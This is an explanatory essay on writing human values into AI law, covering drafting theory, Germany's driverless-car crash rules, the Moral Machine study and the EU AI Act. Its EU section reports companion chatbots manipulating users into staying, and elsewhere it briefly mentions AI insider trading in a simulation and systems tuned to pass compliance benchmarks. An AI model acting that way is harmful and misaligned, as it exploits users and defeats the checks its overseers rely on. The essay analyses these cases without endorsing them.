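# Writing human values into AI law, and whether to regulate AI or pause it

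## What regulating and pausing mean, and how a moral aim becomes a rule

AI regulation is the law that governs how people and companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Some of it serves economic ends, but much of it is meant to protect things people value on moral grounds, such as dignity, fairness or human life. Courts can't enforce a value like dignity directly, so someone first has to turn it into a description of conduct that an inspector can check and a judge can punish. Part of the value tends to be lost in the process. Some people doubt that any set of conditions is enough for the most capable systems, at least for now, and want their development to slow down or stop.

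People in this debate often use its terms loosely. Strictly, regulation means binding conditions on developing or using AI, plus an authority with the power to enforce them. A company's public promise about safety is regulation only if a court or an agency can hold the company to it. A pause is a temporary halt to some AI development or use, with a date or a condition for starting again. A pause adopted by a profession or by one or more governments is a moratorium. Pacing means that developers deliberately slow, but do not halt, the gains in what their systems can do. Abandonment means giving up a line of development with no plan to resume.

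In practice, regulating and pausing overlap. A law that forbids anyone to release a powerful model without a licence from a government agency is regulation, but it works as a halt for a developer whose application the agency rejects. The halt is a pause if the agency names the condition that would change its decision, and close to abandonment if no condition would. A lasting pause also needs most of what regulation needs, including a definition of the activity, a way to detect it and a penalty. If ten companies agree to stop training larger models and one secretly continues, the other nine fall behind, and nobody can make the tenth stop without a law. Proposals from 2023 to 2026 divided researchers on the separate question of whether anybody should stop at all.

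### Three ways for a law to carry a value

The simplest way to turn a moral aim into a rule is to forbid a wrong. A statute against fraud rests on the judgement that cheating people is wrong, and anyone can see that judgement in what the statute forbids.

A law can also express a value through its procedure, by giving the people it affects a say. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses the American case. If a federal agency drew up criteria for certifying or restricting AI models, those criteria would probably count as "substantive rules of general applicability", and the Administrative Procedure Act would require the agency to publish them for public comment. This requirement gives the public a chance to argue before the criteria are adopted, without defining what a safe model is. However, it does not extend to military or foreign affairs matters or to emergency rules. The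 approval of AI models could plausibly fall under any of these exceptions, so the public might lose its say over the systems that worry people most.

A law can also require the AI system itself to behave in certain ways. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys "legal alignment", a young field that draws on law for that work. Kolt and colleagues distinguish it from regulation, which puts duties on the firms and people who make or use AI. Legal alignment concerns the system's design. For example, a trading system could be designed not to trade on inside information, whether or not any court would hold the system responsible. Existing law does not treat AI systems as bearers of legal duties, so a legislature that wanted this result would for now have to act through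 the developer. It would also have to decide which values the system should follow, a question China and the United States have answered differently, with China requiring certain values and the United States demanding neutral models.

### From "do not deceive" to an enforceable rule

One modest moral aim is that a chatbot must not deceive the people who talk to it. Turning this aim into an enforceable rule takes about seven decisions, and most of them change the aim slightly.

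The drafter first has to name the value, which is hard because people object to deception for different reasons. Lies cost people money, and they also take a choice away from the person who acts on them. A law written to prevent financial loss can leave out a chatbot that flatters its user, but one written to protect choice probably has to cover it.

The drafter next has to define the conduct. Deceiving someone ordinarily means saying what you believe to be false in order to make them believe it, so the definition depends on the speaker's beliefs and intent. Kolt and colleagues point out that legal concepts such as intent and *mens rea* (the guilty mind that a criminal conviction usually requires) do not transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. The drafter may therefore define deception by its likely effect, as a statement that would leave a reasonable user with a false belief about something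 that matters to a decision. This definition is workable, but it covers slightly different conduct, including an honest mistake about a train time.

No inspector can measure false beliefs across millions of conversations, so the law needs a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the value. One candidate is disclosure, which requires the chatbot to tell users that it is a machine. An inspector can check this in a minute, but it prevents only one lie. A more ambitious proxy is a test in which the chatbot may answer falsely no more than 2 percent of a fixed set of 1,000 questions about prices and refunds. The test covers more, but it is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A chatbot could answer all 1,000 questions truthfully and still mislead customers about the extended warranty. Kolt and colleagues see the same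 danger in any benchmark for legal compliance, since developers who tune a system to score well may unintentionally build one that breaks the law in ways that are hard to detect.

The duty has to fall on a person or company, because a chatbot has no money or licence to lose. It could fall on the company that trained the underlying model, the shop that put the chatbot on its website, or perhaps the platform that carries its messages. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how a law that deals with the model and the platform separately may miss harm that arises from the two together. Harm from online content often comes from the service around a model, which ranks and recommends what the model produces.

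Plain mistakes also happen at this step. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate four English legal statements into executable code. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm, two of them because they put the obligation on the wrong people. Four statements and an old model are weak evidence about current systems, but this is an ordinary drafting error that people can overlook until a case depends on it.

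This wrong is hard to detect because a person whom a chatbot has deceived doesn't know to complain, so the enforcer needs test customers, records of conversations or access to the system. Wiles argues that governing an AI system doesn't require anybody to understand its reasoning, only to state what it must, may and must not do, and then to check whether it complied. That seems right for the disclosure proxy but inadequate for deception in the fuller sense. Two chatbots can give the same false answer, one because of a gap in its data and the other because its developer rewarded it for sales, and most people would want the law to treat those cases differently.

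The sanction has to be large enough to deter operators even though some breaches go undetected. If the fine is $10,000 and the enforcer catches one deception in a thousand, each deception costs the operator $10 on average, so a chatbot that earns $15 from each one is still profitable. The legislature can raise the fine, pay for more inspectors, or let the enforcer order the chatbot offline until the operator fixes it. Such an order is a pause imposed under ordinary consumer law.

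The disclosure rule assumed a text window. It has to be revised once the chatbot makes phone calls, or negotiates with another company's chatbot, where disclosing that it is a machine is useless. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) doubts that such revisions will happen in time. American agencies face so many procedural hurdles in making rules that they increasingly avoid doing so, a problem known as ossification. They rely instead on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less open to public scrutiny. Kolt and colleagues have more trust that the law can adapt, through amendments and through courts that reinterpret existing wording, but they also accept that legal responses to new technology often come late.

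### When the law gets its content

Much of the trouble in that sequence comes from deciding things early, but a lawmaker can also leave them until later. Legal writers call a norm a rule if the lawmaker fixes its content in advance, as in "Say in the first message that you are a machine." They call it a standard if a court or agency settles the content when it applies the norm to a case, as in "Take reasonable care not to mislead." (Technical standards, the specifications engineers write for products, are something else.) Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because the judge and everyone else who wants to know what they require has to work it out.

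Suppose a rule costs *R* to draft and *r* each time somebody applies it, and a standard costs *S* to draft and *s* to apply. The rule is cheaper in total once the number of applications exceeds (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*). With invented figures of $2 million and $10 for the rule, and $200,000 and $100 for the standard, the rule becomes cheaper after 20,000 applications. Whether AI law reaches that number depends on what counts as an application. A popular chatbot has 20,000 conversations in a morning, but its operator works out the law only once for each design. If each design counts as one application, the standard may stay cheaper for years. If the technology also forces a rewrite of the rule every year, the drafting cost *R* recurs every year.

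Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely than standards, because they can more easily find out what a rule requires before they act. But rules fit some cases badly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives examples from the European Union's AI Act. A process requirement that works for credit scoring in a bank may be wrong for content moderation on a platform, and deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound) escape the Act's heaviest obligations because they do not fit neatly into its high-risk categories. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues for leaving some of the Act's content open, because moderate legal uncertainty lets companies and regulators negotiate what an abstract requirement means in practice and learn by doing so. This is an argument for standards while a technology is young, though it leaves small developers guessing what the law requires in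 the meantime.

Fixing a rule's content in advance never quite succeeds anyway, because its words don't clearly cover or exclude every case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart held that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate with it, and that around the core lies a "penumbra" of cases where the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to. Deduction can't settle those cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them. Hart later called this feature of language open texture. The word "chatbots" in a legal duty also has open texture. A program that answers customers' typed questions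 is in the core. A talking satnav, a video game character and an assistant that drafts emails its owner sends unread each resemble the core case in some ways but not others, and new products will raise more such cases.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent at Harvard, denied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the core comes from the word alone. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. It is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, yet a judge can't tell whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. In Fuller's other example, a statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a late train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but Fuller suggests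 that a judge who frees the passenger and fines the other man has been faithful to the law. The example carries over almost unchanged to two chatbots under a statute against false statements. One has told its user falsehoods, but in a detective story the user asked for. The other has said only true things about a loan, but has left out enough to badly mislead the borrower about the interest. A judge who looks only at the word "false" would punish the first chatbot and clear the second.

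In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Frederick Schauer (2008) finds only a loose connection between this dispute over interpretation and the larger one about whether law and morality are separate. Hart was a legal positivist. He held that it is not necessarily true that laws satisfy the demands of morality, though they often do (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Legal Positivism*). If a government validly enacted a duty on chatbots to tell residents that a poisoned reservoir is safe, Hart would call it a wicked law, but a law all the same, and would say that this doesn't settle whether to obey it. Fuller thought that lawmaking has its own internal morality, a "morality of order" without which nobody can make law at all. He later listed its demands, including that laws be public, clear and possible to obey. A statute that required chatbots never to state a falsehood would fail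 the last of these, since no developer can guarantee it.

Ronald Dworkin, who succeeded Hart at Oxford, focused on cases that no rule clearly covers. Hart accepted that judges must then make some new law. Dworkin objected that lawyers in such cases never argue as though no existing law applied, and that it is unfair to hold a defendant liable under a law that did not exist at the time of the act. He held that the law contains moral principles as well as rules, and that these principles bind the judge when the rules give no answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Hart's behalf that a judge can make new law and still work under legal constraints, much as a legislature works under a constitution. A company facing the first lawsuit over some new kind of chatbot deception may be held to a partly new norm if Hart is right, whereas if Dworkin is right, the principle already applied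 and the company should have anticipated it.

People who train AI models have run into the same problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares a model to a judge. A judge extrapolates from precedent and a model from its training data, and both meet new cases in which the past supports several answers, so the choice among them has to rest on some principle or value. Caputo pairs Dworkin's emphasis on principles with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles. Caputo also pairs the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy with case-based alignment, which guides a model by a store of earlier decisions.

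*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines an experiment that gathered principles for Constitutional AI from the public, and finds many of them too vague to pass as statutes. It also notes that Constitutional AI has no explicit check on whether a principle applies to a given situation, which is a large part of a court's work.

### Law as a floor, and a short list of commands

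Even a perfectly drafted law would cover only part of what people care about. Kolt and colleagues write that law often doesn't address important moral questions and encodes "only a small subset of a community's values". For example, legal systems commonly punish fraud, perjury and false advertising, but mostly leave people free to lie to their friends. A chatbot that tells a lonely user it missed them probably commits no fraud. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe compliance with law as a lower bound for safe and ethical AI, "necessary, but not sufficient".

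It is easy to accept that complying with the law is not enough, but the claim that compliance is always necessary is hard to reconcile with other points in the same survey. Kolt and colleagues write that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and that even ordinary laws sometimes deserve breaking, as when a driver exceeds the speed limit in a medical emergency. If a decent agent must sometimes break the law, compliance is not quite a minimum standard. It is also unclear who should decide when to break it, since, as they concede, AI systems that pick which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law. The claim holds up best for tolerably just laws in ordinary circumstances. It matters there because researchers have already caught AI systems doing things that would be illegal for a person, such as insider trading in a simulation.

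L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a different kind of floor: a list of commands, short enough to memorise, agreed on by every nation that develops AI models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), he complains that AI companies' published principles and legislators' drafts are too long and too technical for the public they affect. He expects that ten people asked what an AI agent may do would give ten confused answers. The article offers five commands as examples: humanity keeps ultimate authority over AI, and AI systems must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable. Reif grants that such a list cannot replace regulation or technical safety work. He argues that it should come first, as the commandments came before the detailed codes of Leviticus and Deuteronomy in the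 Bible, because a society in the middle of a change needs to know at once what is forbidden.

These commands are short, but in Kaplow's sense they are standards. Kaplow separates a law's complexity from when it gets its content, and "Do not cause harm" is about as simple as a law can be while leaving almost everything to be settled afterwards. Reif's hope that everyone will recognise a breach instantly is therefore reasonable for Hart's core cases, such as a chatbot that poses as somebody's grandson and asks for bail money. In the penumbra, the ten people will again give ten answers. The list names values and only hints at conduct. It supplies no proxy and no way to detect a breach, and it addresses its commands to machines that cannot pay a fine. Reif does ask that everyone who builds or uses AI answer for what it does, but he doesn't say to whom. Until somebody fills those gaps, a document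 much like the ones he finds unreadable, written by the company that trains the model, will define "deceive".

The case for detailed law starts from that gap. Kolt and colleagues value law because it is granular. Courts test its words in real disputes, each decision settles a little more of their meaning, and the process is at least partly open to the public. They contrast this with the companies' own specifications, in which a principle such as "uphold fairness" comes with only a few short scenarios. But they acknowledge that a highly abstract principle like "do what's good for humanity" can in some circumstances steer a model effectively, so a short list of principles might be more effective in training than in court.

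Dickinson also values accumulated cases but argues against new AI-specific statutes. The argument is that fraud by chatbot is still fraud, and the general law of fraud, contract and civil wrongs already contains centuries of detail about it. AI-specific statutes would write into law guesses about a technology that lawmakers cannot predict, and large incumbent companies would help shape them. This is persuasive for the misleading warranty, where a court can order the seller to pay the customer back. It is weaker for harms that no payment can repair, because general law mostly applies after somebody has suffered the loss.

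## Germany's law on how driverless cars may choose in a crash

In 2021 Germany passed a law that limits how carmakers may program a driverless car to choose when it can't stop in time and can only hit one person or another. A human driver in that situation reacts in a fraction of a second, and a court judges the reaction afterwards. A carmaker's engineers have months to decide, and their decision applies to every car that runs the software.

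### From an ethics commission to a statute

The law began with an ethics commission that the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, whose fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. Many concern licensing, liability and data, and under one, makers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise.

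For the crashes that remain, the commission put human life above animals and property. It strictly prohibited any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited "offsetting" victims against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under its rules, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

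The commission saw problems even with putting people before property. A car that hits a road tanker to spare a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and damage to property could also black out a whole city. The commission kept the priority anyway because engineers could build it into cars and it would reduce harm in most cases.

Within weeks, the ministry promised to implement and enforce the guidelines, according to Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017). Four years later, parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). A car that drives without a human driver in an officially approved area must now have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one protected interest or another is unavoidable, it must consider their importance and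 give human life the highest priority. If the unavoidable choice is between human lives, it must not weigh those lives further by personal characteristics.

The government gave its reasons with its bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren* (2021). It based the limits on Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which guarantees human dignity and the right to life. The government decided against listing dilemmas with an answer to each, because any such list would have gaps. Section 1e therefore sets a firm rule about personal characteristics within a much looser standard about reducing harm.

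### One pedestrian against two, and a child against an older adult

In a hypothetical case, a car comes round a bend and can't stop in time. It will kill two pedestrians if it stays in its lane and one if it swerves. All three are healthy adults crossing the road. The ban on weighing personal characteristics doesn't settle the choice, because the size of a group isn't a characteristic of anyone in it. The duty to reduce harm favours swerving, but section 1e doesn't expressly require the maker to count lives, and the constitution may restrict counting. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. In the commission's summary, sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims degrades those sacrificed to mere instruments.

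The BMVI Ethics Commission thought that programming a car in advance could be different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. It compared the case to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone. If each of the three pedestrians is equally likely to stand in any of the three places, each has a 2/3 chance of dying when the car stays in its lane and a 1/3 chance when it swerves, so all three would choose the car that swerves. The argument depends on everyone facing the same risk. Someone who usually walks alone gains less from software that protects groups, and may even be worse off. The commission made its argument conditional on reducing the risk to every road user equally.

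The ethics commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It allowed that the answer might differ when all of them are already in danger, and reported that its members had not reached a consensus. Section 1e doesn't repeat the ban on offsetting victims against one another, so the law largely leaves open the choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting two.

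Suppose the car must hit either an eight-year-old or a seventy-year-old. The law rules out age as the reason for the choice but leaves open whom the car hits, so the engineers need some other ground, such as staying in the lane or taking the path with more room to brake. They could use each person's chance of survival, but that can bring age back in. Say, with invented figures, that a crash at the same speed would kill the child 20 percent of the time and the older adult 40 percent of the time, because older bodies are frailer. Software that minimises expected deaths would then always steer into the child. That choice would rely on physical constitution, which the government's reasons for the law list among the forbidden characteristics. If the risks differed because the car had less room to brake on one side, the same calculation would probably be lawful.

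European Union law has a similar tension. Carmakers in Germany can now use an EU approval instead of the national one, under a 2022 regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The regulation's original text forbids weighting by personal characteristics, in almost the same words as the German law, but adds that makers should take the vulnerability of road users into account. The drafters probably meant that pedestrians and cyclists are more vulnerable than people inside cars, but frailty also makes a pedestrian more vulnerable, and frailty is a personal characteristic.

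The law is clearer when the choice is between a passenger and a pedestrian. Germany's implementing regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), forbids cars from giving the people outside them lower priority than their occupants, and the EU text does the same. A manufacturer therefore can't lawfully sell a car that puts its owner's safety above a bystander's.

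### What forty million answers showed

While the commission was meeting, researchers were asking the public the same kind of question. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) describes an online game in ten languages. Each round showed a driverless car about to crash, and the player chose between two outcomes. The researchers varied the victims' number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species. They also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. They estimated how much each feature mattered by comparing how often players spared characters with and without it.

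Players from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Awad and colleagues found three broad clusters of countries: Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and China, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. The differences between countries correlated with their institutions and deep cultural traits.

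The players chose to take part, and they were disproportionately young, male and educated. Coverage was also uneven, with only 130 countries supplying 100 or more responses, according to MIT News. Forty million answers make random error tiny but don't correct these biases. The skew in age and sex is somewhat less of a concern because, in the researchers' analysis, neither made much difference to the main preferences.

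A deeper problem is that the game forced players to choose. A player who thought age irrelevant could show this only by answering inconsistently. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised this objection in *Nature* in 2020. When they offered people the option of a car that treats the lives equally, most preferred it. The Moral Machine may therefore show how people choose between lives when forced to, which is weaker evidence that they want a car to take age into account at all.

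### Preferences against principle

German law puts people before animals, as most players did, and leaves room for their preference for saving more lives. It does not allow their preference for sparing the young, a conflict that Awad and colleagues noted. Most players also spared law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers. It is unclear whether the law allows this, because jaywalking is something a person does and may not count as a "personal characteristic".

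One reason to follow public opinion is that these cars will drive among people who never agreed to the risk, and an unelected commission has no obvious authority to decide for them. Another is that if driverless cars are safer on average, but people refuse them because the cars' choices seem monstrous, more people will die in ordinary crashes. One argument for favoring the young resembles the commission's own argument about numbers. Everybody is young before they are old, so a person choosing a policy at birth might well prefer cars that spare children, since that policy offers more expected years of life. But this argument fails the commission's test of equal benefit, because a seventy-year-old alive when the software arrives is past the years in which it would have helped and faces only the added risk.

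One argument for relying on principle is that the players also tended to spare the fit over the unfit and people of high status over people of low status. A legislature that followed the survey on age would need a reason to ignore it on status, and that reason would have to be a principle about which differences between people may count. Constitutional rights exist partly to protect people whom a majority values less. Poll results would also differ between countries, so a car might have to follow different priorities after crossing a border.

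Principle seems a better guide than public opinion on personal characteristics. Public opinion is more useful where principle gives no clear answer, as in the choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting two, where the commission couldn't agree but the players strongly preferred one option. Even there, a forced-choice game is a poor way to find out what people would accept after some thought. The British government has tried a slower method on a different question, holding six workshops in three locations where members of the public discussed how safe driverless cars should be.

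### Whether anyone can check

The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, Germany's motor transport authority, enforces the law and issues the national operating permits. A maker must give a binding declaration that its car meets the conditions in section 1e. In its reasons for the law, the government accepts that the authority can't yet test every technical requirement, and it lets the declaration suffice for a transitional period so as not to slow the technology down. Under the 2022 regulation, the authority can later demand access to a maker's software and algorithms, and it must withdraw a permit if the maker's declaration was false. It can also suspend the permit while it investigates, which is a pause in the strict sense. A withdrawal stays in force during an appeal.

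How much an inspector can learn from the software depends on how the maker built it. In one common design, one part of the program identifies objects, another predicts their movements, and a third scores possible manoeuvres and picks the best. An inspector can read the scoring formula and see whether it includes age. Other systems use one large neural network that learns from examples to turn camera images into steering and braking. Such a network may have learned to swerve away from children because the human drivers in its training data did, even though no line of its code mentions children.

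The inspector could test whether age affects the car's choice by simulating pairs of crashes that differ only in one pedestrian's age. If the car behaves the same way within each of 3,000 pairs, the inspector can be about 95 percent confident that age changes its choice in fewer than one in 1,000 crashes of the kind simulated. A difference would be harder to interpret, because children are smaller and move less predictably. The regulation requires the car to predict how people will move, so it might take another path for lawful reasons. Records of real crashes may not show whether age affected the choice either. The Road Traffic Act lists thirteen kinds of data that the car's keeper must store, including speed, position and weather, but none expressly covers how the software classified the people in front of the car.

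Section 1e forbids a system that "provides for" weighting by personal characteristics. A maker whose network learned such a weighting by accident could argue that nobody provided for it. The commission anticipated part of this problem. It wanted self-learning systems kept off the road if they undermined its rules, and it suggested that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of test scenarios. A court guided by the purpose of section 1e would probably look at what the car does, whatever its engineers intended, but the text doesn't require that reading.

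### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a standard in the legal sense, and it doesn't rank lives. It is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

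In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, the Department for Transport acknowledges that no clear definition of the phrase has emerged. It proposes instead to test five kinds of behaviour: vehicle control, handling of hazards, obedience to traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adaptability to road conditions. An examiner can observe all of these, so they are easier to check than a hidden preference about age. They are still proxies, and the department is predicting that a car with the right behaviours will make the roads safer overall.

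Some respondents wanted a higher standard because of what the technology can already do. The department cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, which found that its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. But the department kept the standard at "careful and competent". It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that extra demands would depart from a planned United Nations regulation and delay the safety gains.

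The British standard gives little help with the two crashes above, because careful drivers seldom get into them and those who do might reasonably react in different ways. The German commission saw the same difficulty in using a human driver as the model. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, from the circumstances, whereas engineers have to write the car's instructions beforehand.

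Britain's system is also less advanced. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under an earlier act of 2018. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

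## The European Union's AI Act: from dignity and rights to bans and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers most AI systems sold or used in the EU's 27 countries, whereas Germany's crash law covers one kind of machine and one kind of choice. The values behind the Act are health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose first article protects human dignity. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

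The Act turns those values into duties mainly by banning a short list of practices and by allowing a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring, only if the companies and agencies involved control the risks. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter disclosure duties, and most other AI carries almost none. A separate chapter covers the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and deepfakes. In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system.

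### What Article 5 forbids

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list the eight practices that Article 5 of the Act originally banned:

- manipulating or deceiving people in a way that causes significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that causes significant harm
- social scoring, when a score based on someone's behaviour or personality leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
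- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to work out someone's race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation
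- identifying people remotely in real time in public places for law enforcement, except to find certain victims or suspects or to prevent threats such as a terrorist attack

Some of these bans are close to rules in the legal sense. For example, an inspector can find out fairly easily whether a call centre uses emotion recognition software on its staff. The first two are standards, because they depend on terms that are open to interpretation, such as "manipulative" and "significant harm".

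The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and on systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second ban responds to "nudification" apps. Its definition of a forbidden image is narrow and leaves out cartoons and physically impossible bodies. A provider breaches either ban by selling a system meant to produce such material. Selling a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces it is also a breach if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so even these bans contain a standard.

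### A chatbot that pleads with its user to stay

The European Commission traces the ban on manipulation to human dignity. Its objection to AI systems that reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends" is close to the one Germany's constitutional court raised in the hijacked plane case. But a system can treat its users as tools and still be lawful, because the ban applies only when several conditions are all met. Somebody must have put the system on the EU market or used it there. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission wants authorities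 to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

Suppose an adult who lives alone talks to a companion app every evening. When the user types around eleven that it is time for bed, the chatbot replies that it will be all alone and asks how the user can leave it like this. The user stays until one. After eight months of this, the user is exhausted, has stopped seeing friends and is seriously depressed.

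Pleas of this kind are common. The Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and two colleagues studied how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. The chatbots used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37 percent of these conversations, according to the Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025). In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) calls the tactic a "relational dark pattern". A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own interests.

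**Technique.** The plea may be deceptive, because the chatbot presents a loneliness that it probably doesn't feel, but it isn't subliminal, since the user reads every word. The better argument is that it is purposefully manipulative, which the Commission takes to mean designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aiming to do so. The company will answer that nobody wrote the line and that the model picked it up in training, but the Commission also applies the ban to systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. It makes an exception for behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. An authority could measure how often the pleas occur by opening test accounts. If it staged 1,000 farewells and found such tactics in 37 percent of them, it would know the true rate to within about three percentage points. It is harder to establish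 from outside whether the behaviour is incidental. The best evidence would be the company's training records, which would show, for instance, whether it had rewarded the model for long sessions.

**Distorted behaviour.** The Commission says awareness is no defence if people still can't resist the influence, so it may not help the company that the user knew this was software and knew what time it was. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and helps people judge for themselves. A plea that hides a commercial interest in longer sessions looks like manipulation by that standard. Authorities usually consider the effect on the average member of the group the system targets, a test borrowed from consumer law. If the system tailors its messages to each person, they may consider the effect on that person instead.

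One user's case proves little about whether the plea led to a decision the user would not otherwise have made, because nobody can rerun the evening without it. Comparing groups would help. In an invented example, the company tests two farewells on 10,000 users each. After a plain goodbye, 500 users go on chatting for half an hour, and after a plea, 1,500 do. The plea therefore kept about 1,000 people who would otherwise have left. If it drove away nobody who would have stayed, the chance that it made the difference for any one of the 1,500 is about two in three. App companies routinely run tests like this, but they have no reason to publish them. The Commission makes the requirement easier to meet by accepting a likely effect as enough.

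The case would probably depend on whether the harm was significant. One night of short sleep doesn't count. The Commission regards brief and reversible effects as less serious unless they occur frequently, and it asks authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. Its examples include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and might lead to suicidal behaviour. But it admits that psychological harm is difficult to measure, and it excludes harm from causes outside the system that the provider could not foresee. Lonely people are already more likely to be depressed before they install a companion app. To separate the app's effect from the loneliness that led people to it, researchers would need to follow many users for months, ideally with some chosen at random to receive plain goodbyes. The company could run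 this study most easily, though it has the least incentive to learn the result.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities wouldn't help this user, because the Commission doesn't count loneliness, which can happen to anyone, as a "specific social or economic situation". If the user were fifteen, the ban would apply because of age, and the authority would not have to show that the plea impaired an informed decision. A case about children, or one based on the company's records of thousands of users, therefore has a much better chance than one adult's complaint.

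Which authority could obtain those records depends on who built the model. If the same company makes both the app and the model it runs on, the case generally goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act. Under the Digital Omnibus, the office can order a company to keep its data, explain its system and open its premises to inspectors. If the app runs on another company's model, a national authority usually handles the case.

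### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The second is when it serves a purpose on a list covering biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A provider can exempt a system in the second group by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task.

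Suppose a city buys software that scores housing benefit claims and flags the ones that look ineligible. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system, and reduce the risks until those that remain are "acceptable". The provider initially makes that judgement itself. Outside regulated products, only biometric systems may need an independent assessor before they go on sale.

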